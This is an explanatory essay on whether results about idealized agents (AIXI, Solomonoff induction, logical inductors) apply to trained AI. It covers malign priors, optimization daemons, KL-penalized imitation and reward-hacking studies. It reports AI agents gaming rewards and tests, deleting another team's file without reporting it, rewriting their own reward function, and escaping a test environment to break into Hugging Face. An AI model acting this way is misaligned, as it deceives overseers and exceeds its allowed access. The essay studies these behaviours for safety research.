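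The limits exclude detailed simulations of other universes, but a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* pointed out that they usually exclude detailed simulations of our own universe too. The programs that remain are approximations, and the best of them might be another, more efficient predictor with goals of its own. Neither Bushnaq's bound nor Solomonoff's rules this out. A defender of the method answered that science also works with approximations and that the method still predicts well. Accuracy on average is enough for many purposes, but not when a single false prediction would do irreversible harm.

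### Malign traders

Traders in a logical inductor could play the same role as the beings in Christiano's argument. A trader is a program, and the definition allows it to contain a reasoner with its own goals. Such a trader could make money by betting accurately, then spend it to move a price that somebody relies on. The computability objection has little force here, because the inductor is computable and its traders can respond to prices without calculating them in advance. The limit on a trader's running time gives only temporary protection, because that limit rises from day to day.

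Suppose engineers will build a dam only if the inductor gives it at least a 50% chance of holding. An accurate price for "the dam holds if they build it" would be 90 cents. A trader with most of the money in the market sells shares until the price falls to 40 cents. If the engineers built the dam and it held, the trader would lose 60 cents per share. But they don't build it, so the market refunds the bets and the trader keeps its money. In Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem, a trader can keep an agent taking $5 instead of $10 in the same way, even if it wasn't designed to.

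As in that problem, occasional exploration would make the trader lose money, but here exploration would mean building dams that might collapse. The theorem that no trader can exploit the market limits how much a trader can earn. It doesn't cover the decisions people make because of the market's prices, or establish whether a trader with such goals would become rich enough to matter. John Wentworth wondered whether logical inductors handle predictions that affect the world better than Solomonoff induction does, but he didn't know.

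### Learned subprograms with their own goals

The malign prior is an extreme case of a more general worry, that a search for programs that do a job well may find one with goals of its own. People in the field call such a program an optimization daemon. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* compares this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who often pursue other things. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger discusses the same possibility in trained models, and distinguishes the loss function used in training from the objective a model learns to pursue. An optimization daemon only needs to perform well during training, and doesn't need a simulated universe or any belief about simulators.

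In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Taylor described an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The agent can design the rocket itself, or simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens' rocket might reach Neptune but also carry robots that serve the aliens. Taylor argued that daemons shouldn't be a problem for idealized agents, and in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* she turned to agents that use their computing power as efficiently as possible. A commenter thought that well-designed minds might not develop sophisticated daemons at all. The brain's visual system, for example, never seems to try to take over.

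Christiano's *Open question* asks whether the smallest circuit that does a job could contain a daemon. A daemon that predicts well only because this serves its goals has to work out that it should predict well. A circuit that predicted well without this reasoning would be smaller. This suggests that the smallest circuit has no daemon, but Christiano had no proof and thought the opposite might be true. Even a proof wouldn't cover ordinary training, which doesn't find the smallest circuit.

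Arbital's *Optimization daemons* lists conditions that would prevent daemons, such as a search too weak to find them or a set of possible programs too limited to contain any. A three-layer network with fewer than a trillion neurons and no loops would probably meet the second condition. A commenter in another discussion argued similarly that results about searches over programs of different lengths don't apply to deep learning, because training adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed.

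*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* suggests that the two kinds of search may still be similar. Simple functions may correspond to many more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones, much as a simple program has many longer equivalents. Bushnaq proves an error bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks that replaces program length with the share of parameter settings that give nearly the same predictions. But he doubts that every type of network has the same bias as a universal machine, and he couldn't prove that even transformers that write out their reasoning have it, though they can simulate such a machine within limits.

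## When does a conclusion about an ideal agent carry over to a real one?

A conclusion about an ideal agent carries over to a real one if it doesn't depend on what the ideal leaves out, usually a limit on computing power or time. AI safety researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some think the sensible first step is to solve a problem for a computer of unlimited size. Others expect real AI systems to be too messy for us to learn much about them from such solutions.

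### The case for assuming unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky calls the first approach the methodology of unbounded analysis, and *Unbounded analysis* explains it with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he argued that no machine could ever play chess. His reasoning was that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas the position on a chessboard doesn't determine the next move.

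In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly by working through every possible continuation of the game. No computer could finish that search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what a chess program had to do. Someone who can't solve a problem even with infinite computing power can't solve it with less.

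*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) describes how researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) imagined designing a safe AI for a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for obstacles that would remain even with that much computing power. One obstacle was mathematical reasoning. If each bit of a sequence gives the truth value of one sentence, Solomonoff induction assigns probability zero to the whole set of consistent answers that obey the axioms of Peano arithmetic. More computing power wouldn't change this, so the researchers needed a new definition, and their search for one led to logical inductors.

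A reviewer complained that an earlier MIRI algorithm took exponential time. Soares replied that the existing ideals were uncomputable, so even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress. He answered the objection that real agents will rely on rules of thumb by saying that rules approximating something that wouldn't work probably won't work well either.

A reader of nostalgebraist's essay on malign priors compared ideal agents to worst-case running times in computer science. Quicksort, a common way of sorting a list, can need about 500 billion comparisons for a million items, but it usually needs about 25 million. The worst case is useful to know because programmers understand what causes it and can tell when it won't occur. However, they learned this partly by running quicksort and timing it, which nobody can do with AIXI.

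*Unbounded analysis* acknowledges that mistakes are harder to catch when nobody can run the code. One mistake is to remove the hard part of the problem. For example, if we ask how an agent could trust a successor and let the agent simulate the successor exactly, the difficulty disappears only because the successor now has to be smaller than the agent. Another mistake is to name the hard part without solving it. Someone could "fix" the anvil problem by adding to AIXI's formula a term for the expected utility of any damage to its hardware, without explaining how to calculate that term. According to *Unbounded analysis*, a paper that was very easy to write may contain one of these mistakes.

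### The case against

In September 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to an assumption he doubted. He contrasted momentum, which has a short, exact formula, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but nobody can write a simple equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate that followed, notes that people disagree even about what the disagreement is.

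Ngo later explained that he was most sceptical about extreme cases. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining ever higher speeds, but a biologist who imagined animals with ever longer lives or ever more offspring might not have discovered evolution. "Perfect fitness" may not mean anything, and Ngo thought the same could be true of perfect rationality.

Demski replied that he also considered rationality closer to fitness, but that biologists still needed the theory of evolution. He added that logical induction was an attempt to make an ideal more realistic. Another reader pointed out that astronomers were wrong to assume that planets move in circles, but that their successors found the true laws by improving on simple models. Ngo answered that planets are unusually easy to describe with mathematics, and that people who want to know what makes start-ups succeed will learn more from experiments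 than from elegant equations. Ngo has since come to accept something very close to the view he criticized.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, asked twelve anonymous experts to assess recent MIRI papers. One raised a more practical objection, that researchers should study whether a fixed system behaves reasonably now, not guarantees about the distant future. The reviewer argued that a system with such a guarantee could still be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing power, and that a system that misses some patterns could be safe if it is appropriately uncertain. The reviewer preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrected a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation was. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

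Despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000, the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI, 2016), followed by $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's summary of the first decision, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), reports agreement that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems all use deep learning, so that condition looks likely to hold. Some reviewers also doubted that logical problems with self-reference would matter for practical AI. One expected a system that reasons with probabilities to avoid these problems by judging its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence that people use. Soares mostly agreed, but wanted a theory that made this intuition precise.

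### Learning from failures

Wyeth thinks that many criticisms of AIXI are roughly correct but too informal to be very useful. A proof that AIXI fails in a certain situation shows which assumption is responsible, and this may help researchers predict when other systems will fail. He points out that complexity theorists often turn the obstacles they meet into theorems.

For example, he and Hutter studied joint AIXI, the variant that predicts its own actions. They found that it fails in the copy environment because the probabilities it predicts add up to less than one, and showed that rescaling them fixes the problem. A language model's probabilities for the next word always add up to one, so it can't fail for this reason. We couldn't have learned this from an informal argument that joint AIXI "can't handle embeddedness".

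Wyeth would also like a proof that straightforward approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves. He wants to delay self-improving AI, and thinks knowing the minimum conditions for self-improvement would help.

### Regular and singular limits

In his debate about malign priors, nostalgebraist borrowed the distinction between regular and singular problems from physics. Physicists often start with a simple system and add a small complication, whose size they call ε. The problem is regular if a small ε changes the answer only a little, and singular if any ε above zero gives a different kind of answer.

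Two equations show the difference. The equation x² + εx − 1 = 0 has the solutions 1 and −1 when ε is zero, and about 0.995 and −1.005 when ε is 0.01. The equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has only one solution, 1, when ε is zero, but two, about 0.99 and −101, when ε is 0.01. Making ε smaller moves the second solution further from zero, but the solution exists as long as ε is above zero.

The flow of air past a wing is a singular problem. If air had no viscosity, it would slide freely along the surface. With any viscosity, the air touching the wing sticks to it, and the speed rises from zero across a thin boundary layer. Lower viscosity makes the layer thinner, but an engineer who ignores the layer will still be badly wrong about the drag on the wing.

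Random exploration can have the same effect. An agent that explores at a fixed rate above zero, as AIQI does, will eventually take a fatal action by chance, even if it would never choose one on purpose. But over a limited time, a low rate changes little. If one of ten actions is fatal and the agent explores in one cycle out of a million, its chance of destroying itself within 1,000 cycles is about 0.01%.

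#### Is the malign prior argument singular?

Nostalgebraist argues that if a program inside the universal prior could calculate that prior exactly, every level would contain the same prior, and one consistent solution would describe them all. A real program can only approximate the prior. Its approximation contains programs with still rougher approximations, and so on, and the predictions at the top depend on the whole series. If each level kept 99% of the accuracy of the level above, only 37% of the original accuracy would remain after a hundred levels. Nostalgebraist doesn't know whether such a series would converge, and sees no reason to assume that the errors are small to begin with.

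A reader agreed that the malign prior argument would fail if the problem were singular, but thought it probably wasn't. Many chess programs have to account for the opponent's moves, which depend on what the opponent expects the program to do, and so on. Some treat the later moves as random and still play well. The reader concluded that treating the inner approximations as exact is often reasonable, but wasn't very confident that this applies to the universal prior.

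The chess example shows that reasoning about other reasoners can be an ordinary problem. But programmers can confirm that this shortcut works by checking whether their programs win games. No comparable test exists for a civilization trying to influence the universal prior.

### Can a program come close to AIXI?

The proof that AIXI isn't limit-computable depends on details that a small change can remove. One of the two causes Leike and Hutter identify is that two actions may have exactly the same value. A program can only estimate the values, and which estimate is higher may keep changing forever. To choose the best action, the program would have to distinguish a tie from a tiny difference.

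A small tolerance solves this. Suppose the agent accepts any action within 0.01 of the best, and switches only when another action's estimated value is more than 0.005 higher than that of its current choice. Once the estimates are accurate to within 0.001, no action can lead another by that much and later trail it by that much, so the agent eventually stops switching.

The other cause is how AIXI counts rewards over an infinite future. Hutter's iterative definition counts only futures in which the percepts never end. If an environment pays a reward of 1 for ten steps and then stops producing percepts, its value is 0. A recursive definition adds up the rewards as they arrive, so the ten steps still count. Leike and Hutter's results depend on which definition they use:

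| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite future, iterative definition | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |
| Infinite future, recursive definition | left open | limit-computable |
| Fixed lifetime, either definition | left open | limit-computable |

The negative results hold for at least one universal machine. They don't prevent a program from approaching a nearly optimal agent if the designer uses the recursive definition or a fixed lifetime.

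An agent that is nearly as good as AIXI on average may not act like AIXI. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the agent accepts any action whose expected value is within 0.01 of the best. If it thinks dropping an anvil on itself has a 0.5% chance of destroying it, that risk lowers the action's expected value by at most 0.005, so the agent may drop the anvil even if AIXI wouldn't. We therefore can't infer which actions an approximation will take from a theorem about how much reward it gets.

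### Approximations that never agree

The philosopher Sven Neth described a related problem for Solomonoff induction in 2022, arguing that two defenses of it conflict. Critics complain that its predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute them. Defenders answer that predictors based on different machines almost surely agree in the end, given enough data, and that a computer can approximate the predictions. Neth argues that approximations based on different machines may never agree.

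The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor p, it builds a binary sequence D one bit at a time, always choosing the bit to which p assigns the lower probability. D is computable because p is. But p never gives the next bit of D a probability above ½, so it never learns the pattern, and it assigns the whole sequence a probability of zero.

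A second predictor, p′, may give D a positive probability. If the data then follow D, p′ becomes almost certain of each new bit while p does no better than guessing, so their disagreement grows with more data. The theorem behind the defenders' first answer requires both predictors to give zero probability to the same events, and here they don't. If two approximations come from different universal machines, the choice of machine may therefore continue to affect their predictions however much data they receive.

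Allowing only approximations that rule out the same sequences would mean assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid. One could also insist that the agent really holds the uncomputable prior and uses approximations only to report it, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold beliefs it can't compute.

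Neth's argument removes the guarantee of agreement, but it doesn't show that disagreement will be common. Putnam's recipe for D runs the predictor p at every step, so such data would probably be rare in nature. They are a greater concern if an opponent has a copy of the predictor's code.

### AIXI as an upper bound

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) draws on AIXI to examine how AI might develop after it reaches the level of a typical person. The paper, by fourteen Google DeepMind researchers including Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Wyeth, defines superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Researchers can study such systems by extrapolating from today's AI or by starting from AIXI, which has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Known algorithms approach that score as they get more computing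 power, which suggests that intelligence can keep rising well beyond the human level.

Genewein and colleagues also tentatively conclude that current methods might lead to superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier. A model trained to predict text learns to compress it, so they view this training as a limited approximation of Solomonoff induction. Work on agents such as Self-AIXI and AIQI suggests that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and developers could add explicit planning. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

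They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a training method, not a trained model that has already seen much of the internet. A specialized system may also beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI's advantage appears only over a very wide range of tasks, and average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours.

The upper bound carries over to real systems without further argument, because no agent can exceed the maximum score. It is less informative about how close they can get. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly increasing computing power to improve steadily, and they compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. The lack of a theoretical barrier is also weak evidence that something is feasible. Shannon's perfect chess program faces no such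 barrier, but no computer can finish its search.

### Checking a particular conclusion

These disputes suggest practical checks, which we can try on Cohen's claim that an advanced agent would seize control of its reward. In the magic box example, the agent holds a card in front of a camera to find out whether its reward comes from the box or from what the camera records. The agent gives up a reward of 0.6 to make the card, and success would bring an extra 0.4 in every later cycle.

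One way to test whether a conclusion carries over is to ask if it still holds when the agent has the limits that the model removed. AIXI isn't limit-computable, but that result doesn't survive this test for an agent with a fixed lifetime, which becomes limit-computable if it can accept actions slightly worse than the best. The case for the card experiment still holds, because it requires only two hypotheses and some arithmetic, which a real agent could manage. It also holds for an agent that accepts slightly worse actions. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10% and has 1,000 cycles left, the experiment raises its expected reward by about 0.04 per cycle, so an agent that accepts anything within 0.01 of the best would still have to try it.

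The conclusion also depends on how the agent is defined. It fails for an agent that cares about the box instead of its reward, and it may fail for one with a dogmatic prior. The claim therefore applies to agents that want reward and are willing to experiment, not to all intelligent agents.

Finally, the conclusion should hold over a realistic length of time. The experiment is worthwhile only with more than 16 cycles left if the camera hypothesis has a probability of 10%, and only with more than 151 cycles left if the probability is 1%. An agent that plans only ten cycles ahead would leave the camera alone in both cases.

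## Do trained AI systems behave as the idealized arguments predicted?

Trained AI systems behave as some of the idealized arguments predicted, but much less uniformly. Agents built from language models often cheat to get a good score, and in one experiment an agent defeated the purpose of a limit meant to keep it close to human behaviour. But cheating rates differ enormously between models, and none of the main studies found a system taking lasting control of its reward. Several predictions, including the one about malign priors, have not been tested directly.

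### Keeping an agent close to an imitator

Developers often train a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model to predict human text, which makes it an imitator of people. Then they use reinforcement learning to increase a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / β(y)), summed over all possible outputs y

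Here π(y) is the probability that the agent produces y, and β(y) is the probability that the imitator does. The divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the agent always does something that the imitator would do one time in 22,000, the divergence is about 10 nats. If the imitator would never do it, the divergence is infinite, so the penalty looks like a good safety measure.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty. The policy's probability for each answer y is β(y) multiplied by exp(R(y)/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where R is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitator gives one answer a probability of 0.1%, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. If λ is 0.1, the agent will give that answer about 96% of the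 time.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied the case where the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor of people trusted by the designers. The agent then stays close to the imitator, but not necessarily to the people. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator is unsure and assigns a 0.5% probability to the person pressing it. An agent that presses the button 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

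Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this uncertainty:

1. Take any hypothesis in the imitator about how people behave. It has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event E happens for the first time. After that, the twin predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward almost perfectly.
2. The twin's program is longer only by the bits needed to describe E, the reward and a search for a good policy. If that takes 40 bits, the twin starts with at least 2^(−40) times the weight of the original.
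3. Before E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no data about people can lower the twin's share.
4. Once E happens, the agent can follow the twin's policy for the rest of its life at a total cost of at most 40 bits, or about 28 nats.

The agent's observations can't rule out the twin or the hell in the dogmatic prior, because both agree with everything the agent has seen. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, the first conversation of 2040 will be unprecedented however much text a model has been trained on by then.

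The theorem shows only that such policies exist. A real agent would have to be capable enough to find one, and that policy would be dangerous only if getting nearly maximal reward required something dangerous, such as taking control of the reward.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher in a written conversation and Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent got a reward between 0 and 1, based on a small sentiment model's rating of how positive the reply was. Mixtral also served as the imitator. The agent could diverge from the imitator by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

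With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. It used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence because the conversation had already been silent, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time.

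GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, rated Mixtral's own teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

They doubt that even one in 22,000 of the relevant conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the agent's behavior differed more from real people's than from the imitator's, as the theory predicts. But the experiment tested only part of the argument. In the theorem, the agent's policy is simple because it maximizes a simple reward, whereas silence is simple whatever the reward. The agent in the experiment also didn't wait for an unprecedented event.

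Cohen and colleagues propose to remedy this with a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns it. Suppose one hypothesis about a driver gives braking 70% and swerving 30%, and another gives braking 90% and swerving 10%. The pessimistic imitator brakes with probability 70%, swerves with probability 10%, and asks a human for help the other 20% of the time. If the leading hypotheses include the true one, an agent with a finite divergence from this imitator can't do anything the human would never do. They could not test the imitator because they had no practical way to approximate it.

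### Does training produce a reward maximizer?

The theorem concerns an agent that seeks the highest possible reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not have to produce such an agent. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If developers rewarded an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward without the pizza.

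The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which include the algorithm that trained the silent teacher. After each attempt, such a method adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The network can change this way without representing the reward, and it may acquire any habit that happened to earn reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

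According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the blogger gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some of the disagreement is about words, since a training algorithm can increase reward without producing a network that pursues it. But Turner's argument doesn't cover agents like AIXI that plan by searching for the highest predicted reward.

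Turner once argued that reward was unlikely to become a system's main goal because the system would form its goals before it knew what reward was. He has withdrawn that argument because language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it. He would accept that he was wrong if an ordinarily trained system chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also tried to interfere with the reward signal.

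As evidence for his view, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gradually led the company's model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Anthropic presents the work more as a warning that milder forms of cheating can in principle develop into something worse. The low rate supports Turner's claim that the model had no strong drive to control its reward, but it doesn't show what later training would do.

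### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested whether models do what they think a grader rewards. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one coding style and OpenAI's leaders prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses the first style 70% of the time and the second copy uses it 40%, the "grader gap" is 30 percentage points. A model that followed the leaders' preference instead would have a negative gap.

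They measured this in OpenAI's o3 model at several stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, while the model's preferences among users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law changed much less. By a late stage, the model's honesty also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool.

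This is the best evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning produces only narrow habits. The model had learned something general enough to make it follow a grader's preferences that it knew only from the invented documents. But the result doesn't meet Turner's test, because the model didn't try to interfere with the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

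### Why cheating rates differ so much

Researchers have far more data on reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a flaw in the task or the grading. But reward hacking is a poor measure of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn to skip difficult tests without considering the grader, and that a model that does consider the grader may behave well to get a good score.

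In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. The figures for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

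| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This range is hard to explain with an argument that applies to every capable agent. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models and cheated the least, while the cheating rates of Google's three models differ by a factor of almost eight. Capability alone evidently doesn't determine how often a model cheats, so the argument also needs assumptions about the agent's goals, which depend on its training.

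The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks, with 475 runs per model. The institute thinks the rate depends largely on training techniques, not just capability.

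How often models cheat also depends on their instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, and all but one cheated when they hadn't been told not to. Strict instructions cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under them.

A low rate doesn't show that a model is indifferent to reward. A reward maximizer might wait for a better opportunity, as Cohen expects, or recognize a test and behave well because it expects that to score well. Cohen's claim is therefore hard to check with such tests, since it is as compatible with a good record as with a bad one.

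### Cheating as a habit that spreads

Cheating changes easily with an agent's surroundings, which is the clearest sign that it isn't a fixed consequence of wanting reward. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and an honest agent could report the fault instead.

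When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams and saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Many of Vaid's agents copied cheats that had failed. A reward maximizer would copy a cheat that had worked for someone else, but it would have little reason to copy a failed one. When an AI reviewer checked the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest teammates greatly reduced cheating, even though they didn't change which code would pass. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

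Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and that it may show them a method that works. Both explanations fit Turner's account better than they fit AIXI. The tendency to cheat could also carry over to new tasks. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

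These models' weights didn't change during the experiments, but training can make such tendencies last. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that cheating learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training on documents that only discussed Claude's tendency to cheat could make it cheat more or less. Turner can accept these findings, since he holds that training strengthens general tendencies. But they also mean that a system could become dangerous without ever making reward its goal.

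### From cheating to controlling the reward

An agent that fools a faulty test gets one good score, but the grader is unchanged, and people can still fix the test or turn the agent off. Cohen's agent would instead take lasting control of its rewards. The two behaviors overlap, since Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring system as cheating, but even an agent that alters a score has usually gained nothing beyond that task.

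InternetUA reports a more serious case from July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. They crossed a boundary that was supposed to contain them, as Cohen would expect of a reward maximizer. But the report doesn't describe any attempt to secure future rewards beyond that one evaluation.

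Most of these tests also involve short tasks, so we can learn little from them about agents with long horizons, which have the most reason to take control of their reward.

### Do networks approximate Solomonoff induction?

A network trained to predict many kinds of sequences can learn to reason like a Bayesian even if nobody programs it to. Suppose half the training sequences are flips of a fair coin, and the other half come from a coin that always lands heads. After three heads in a row, the probability that the sequence came from the second coin is 8/9, so the probability of another head is 17/18, or about 94%. The network minimizes its average loss by predicting that probability.

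In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this idea to programs. They generated training data by running programs on universal Turing machines, to expose networks to a very wide range of computable patterns. If the programs came from the universal prior and training were perfect, the result would be Solomonoff induction. They concluded that such data can teach networks universal prediction strategies, although they had to limit the programs' length and running time.

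Training is never perfect, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much this matters. Suppose a network's total loss, averaged over the training distribution, is at most η bits above that of the ideal predictor. In an environment with prior weight w,

total expected squared error ≤ 1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

For η = 0.01 and w = 2^(−20), the first term in the brackets is 20 and the second is more than 10,000. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur. For example, a network could match the ideal predictor everywhere except following one opening with a probability of one in a million, after which it guesses the next 10,000 bits at random. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its average loss, but in an environment that always begins with that opening, all 10,000 predictions are worthless.

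If we average over environments according to their prior weights, the extra error is only proportional to η. A network can therefore do very well on broad benchmarks and still fail badly in a rare situation. Developers can reduce this risk for a rare but important kind of task by training on more examples of it.

This weakens one reason for trusting a predictor with a good record, as the malign prior argument also tries to do. But the errors in Li and Teng's proof are random guesses, and nothing in the network chooses when they occur.

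### Predictions without a direct test

Some predictions about ideal agents would be hard to test on any trained system. No experiment can run long enough to check whether an agent that explores forever will eventually destroy or disable itself. The Löbian obstacle and Troll Bridge concern agents that act on formal proofs, and language models don't act that way. A language model's caution about its hardware wouldn't settle the anvil problem either, because the model was trained on text that describes computers breaking.

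Researchers could more easily test the imitation theorem's most worrying prediction by looking for an agent that behaves like its imitator until some simple, unprecedented event and then switches to maximizing reward. The silent teacher didn't make this switch.

The malign prior argument also has no direct test. Networks trained on the output of short, fast programs can't provide one, because none of those programs could compute a universe with intelligent life. Matolcsi's version, in which an oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, looks easier to study. Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by training two copies of a model on invented documents about simulators, who want one answer in the first copy's documents and the opposite answer in the second's. If each copy's predictions leaned toward the answer its simulators want, that would show that a model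 can act on such a belief, but not that it would form the belief by itself.
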